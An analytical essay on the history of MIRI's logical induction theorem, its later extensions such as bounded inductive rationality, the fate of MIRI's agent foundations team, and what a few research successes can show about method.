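MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, written mostly in Soares's voice, calls the group's work "deconfusion", which roughly means making people able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Logical induction is one of its examples. Soares says it gives at least a clue to why mathematicians use words like "probably", though not a full answer. This is a modest claim for the group's best-known theorem, and it is hard to test because nobody has a measure of confusion.

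The same update lists logical induction among MIRI's past successes, along with reflective oracles, several theories of decision-making and early statements of problems in AI safety. It then announces a change of method to research that involved writing software to test intuitions. Soares writes that MIRI had previously only known how to speed up its research by hiring "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", but good engineers could also contribute to the new work. MIRI would keep most of this work private. Soares also mentions having stumbled on a solution to one of the group's old problems, and says a paper will be out eventually, perhaps soon.

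He reported that nobody on the project expected it to end soon. MIRI later wrote that the engineering-heavy work was its main focus from 2017 to 2020, and that it then spent several years reorienting. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal view said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The same employee called the agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski, a "slam dunk". So the people at MIRI who kept working much as they had in 2016 seem to have done better than those who tried to scale the work up, which is mild evidence for the older method or for the people who used it.

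In January 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its priority, and that June the agent foundations team left. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. Their judgment was about the deadline as much as the method, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the method works. It did interrupt the research, and Demski (2024) reports in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision and then the search for money took up much of his research time that year.

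Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat are colleagues again. Gillen announces in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they are joining him and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to work on AI alignment. The team is studying concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Resolution is betting on a combination of mathematical theory and automated research. A philanthropic funder has committed $160 million to the nonprofit, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). Gillen isn't sure how much AI will speed up this kind of research. If it helps a lot, the team's results will be a poor test of the 2016 method, which didn't use AI.

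### Extensions of the theorem

The obvious next step after 2016 was to let a logical inductor make decisions. Garrabrant found a problem with this in 2017. An agent that can take either five dollars or ten might start with prices implying that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, so it takes the five. Nobody ever finds out what the ten would have brought, so the traders responsible for the mistake never lose money on it. The group had left unresolved a similar problem, the sixteenth requirement on its 2016 list, which was to give sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood.

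Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, got round the problem by dropping probabilities. Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time it chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is a fast program that recommends an option and promises a reward. They ask two things of the agent:

1. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
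2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and the other pays a distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. A hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises 0.6 is always right, so the agent must raise its estimate to at least 0.6. By the first condition, it must then earn that much on average, which it can't do by betting on digits it can't predict. If the sure option pays only 0.4, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will earn more than that on average, so the agent must learn to take the digit.

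An auction produces such an agent. The hypothesis with the highest bid decides what the agent does, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so the auctioneer hands out allowances to give every hypothesis new chances to bid. On day n, hypothesis number i might receive 1/(n·i²). Over time each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount, but the allowances for all of them together come to about 1.64/n on day n. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total handed out. After 1,000 days that total is about 12.3, an average of 0.012 a day.

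The criterion's consequences resemble those in the 2016 paper. The agent avoids Dutch books in the long run, learns the value of options whose payoffs look random to fast programs, and copes with an offer that depends on a prediction of its own choice. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where standard learning rules end in mutual betrayal. This is the clearest case outside the original paper of a short criterion with many consequences. Two of the three researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University, not MIRI. But the result is weaker evidence of a repeatable method than it looks, because they had the 2016 paper to imitate. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether a modified version would make beliefs obey logic, which is half of what logical induction achieves.

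Demski has since questioned the 2016 criterion's reliance on ordinary logic. The criterion values shares in worlds that obey ordinary logic, so it can't explain why a reasoner should use that logic. (An earlier draft of the paper instead let traders swap a share in a sentence and a share in its negation for a dollar.) Eisenstat has an unpublished version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation needn't add up to a dollar. Demski tries to start without any logic and see which one emerges from trade. For example, a ticket that pays if it rains is never worth less than one that pays if it rains and the morning is cloudy, so anyone should accept the first in exchange for the second. That exchange serves as an implication. His version is a sketch with no computable construction so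 far, so it has no theorem to compare with the old one.

Others use logical induction as a starting point for larger theories. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, suggests that improving the "Garrabrant model" could advance the theory of bounded rationality, and notes that a theory with real predictive power would make some machine learning experiments unnecessary. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compares traders to scientific theories, because each can specialize in some questions without addressing the rest. He also notes that a trader earns nothing for explaining facts that were known before it arrived, whereas scientists give a theory some credit for that.

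In 2026 a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposed two research agendas based on the theorem. One would treat an agent's actions as beliefs that come true because the agent holds them. The other would treat the order in which the algorithm lists its traders as something like the agent's preferences. In the same proposal, the participant criticised the criterion, with good reason, for being too strict. A fast program can calculate the nth binary digit of pi, so for large enough n a logical inductor must be nearly certain of that digit by day n, even though a sensible person with limited time would say 50 per cent. One possible remedy is to protect the prices only against simple traders. Neither agenda has produced a new criterion yet.

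### The lessons people have drawn

Researchers who want to repeat the success can find several lessons in Garrabrant's history, though he didn't write it as a set of instructions. One lesson, from the Benford test, is to set a problem that a proposed solution can clearly fail. Garrabrant used the test to discover that an approach like Solomonoff's didn't work. With a looser question, he might have believed for years that it did. But somebody has to choose the test, and a team can pass the wrong one, which was one reviewer's worry about *Inductive Coherence*. Finite factored sets grew out of a sense that something was philosophically wrong, which no test had captured.

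Garrabrant states one principle himself in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He decided to meet both of his aims with one algorithm, hoping this would force him to find something less hacky than his first solution, and it worked very well. But two partial solutions needn't have anything in common, and the known conflict between three of the seventeen requirements shows that a team can spend years looking for a combination that doesn't exist. It is worth trying to prove that there is no common condition before looking for one.

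The case for writing up ugly versions is stronger, because the history shows how it helped. Garrabrant made blog posts a large part of his motivation in the spring of 2015. While turning the first algorithm into a paper, he noticed its problem with convergence, and he changed the framework so that it and Demski's prior had the same form. That change gave him two algorithms he could compare and an obvious next goal. However, he told Filan that the interesting work on factored sets did not come from polishing the presentation. The first honest write-up probably helps most, and the benefit falls quickly after that.

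Taylor's suggestion about continuity is the usual argument for having people with different tools work together. MIRI made a similar point in 2018, when it reported useful connections between seemingly unrelated lines of work. The best objection comes from Garrabrant, who said in 2021 that he had spent most of the past year thinking alone and that it had been good for him. Earlier, he had made the mistake of averaging his opinions with those of the people around him. His experiences of working alone and with others may be compatible, since he thought of the gambler on his own but needed Taylor's help with the proof.

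Outsiders, including one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, have been the main advocates of searching neighbouring literatures. The later papers do this better. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues compare their agents with the literature on online learning and borrow a definition of randomness that goes back to von Mises. But reading takes time, and people often fail to notice that something they have read applies. Reading Vovk first might have saved Garrabrant and Taylor no more than a day on the proof. It would probably have helped more in 2014, when Garrabrant was looking for a formal test.

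Researchers have continued to duplicate each other's results as the field has grown. Cole Wyeth and another group recently arrived separately at the same model of agents that reason about each other, in which each agent has a single distribution over its own actions and the world. The second group hadn't known of Wyeth's 2025 paper on reflective oracles. Both built on earlier work from around MIRI, so they weren't wholly independent, but the overlap suggests that more than one person could find results of this kind once more than a handful of people are looking.

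### What a handful of attempts can show

Critch's lesson from 2016, about grinding through philosophical questions as mathematics, was broader than any of these. MIRI supports a similar view with examples from the history of science, such as James Clerk Maxwell putting Michael Faraday's intuitions about electromagnetism into equations, but all of its examples are successes. To judge how often this approach works, we would also need to know how many vague intuitions nobody managed to formalize, and historians rarely write about those.

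People ask how logical induction was discovered only because it worked. Suppose a group tries 20 hard questions and has a 5 per cent chance of a striking success with each. It has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one such success, and if it gets one, people will ask how it did so. Even if nothing about the group changes, its next few results will probably be less impressive, because that success was exceptional.

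The sample of later attempts is also so small that a dispute about one theorem can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Cartesian frames, factored sets and bounded inductive rationality were three independent attempts, all made with a method that succeeds either half the time or a tenth of the time. If none of the three counts as a second logical induction, that result is nearly six times as likely under the weaker method. If only factored sets count, exactly one success in three is about one and a half times as likely under the better method.

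The problems also weren't equally hard, because theorists of agents had no long-standing list of requirements to work from. Some of the evidence is private, including most of MIRI's engineering work and Eisenstat's version of the theorem, and private failures are especially easy to leave uncounted.

Soares used to predict each year how much progress MIRI would make in each area of its research, and Garrabrant took over in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Forecasts like these list the problems before anyone knows which will turn out well. A research group that published them every year, with the scores, would leave a much better record of its method than any history of its best result.
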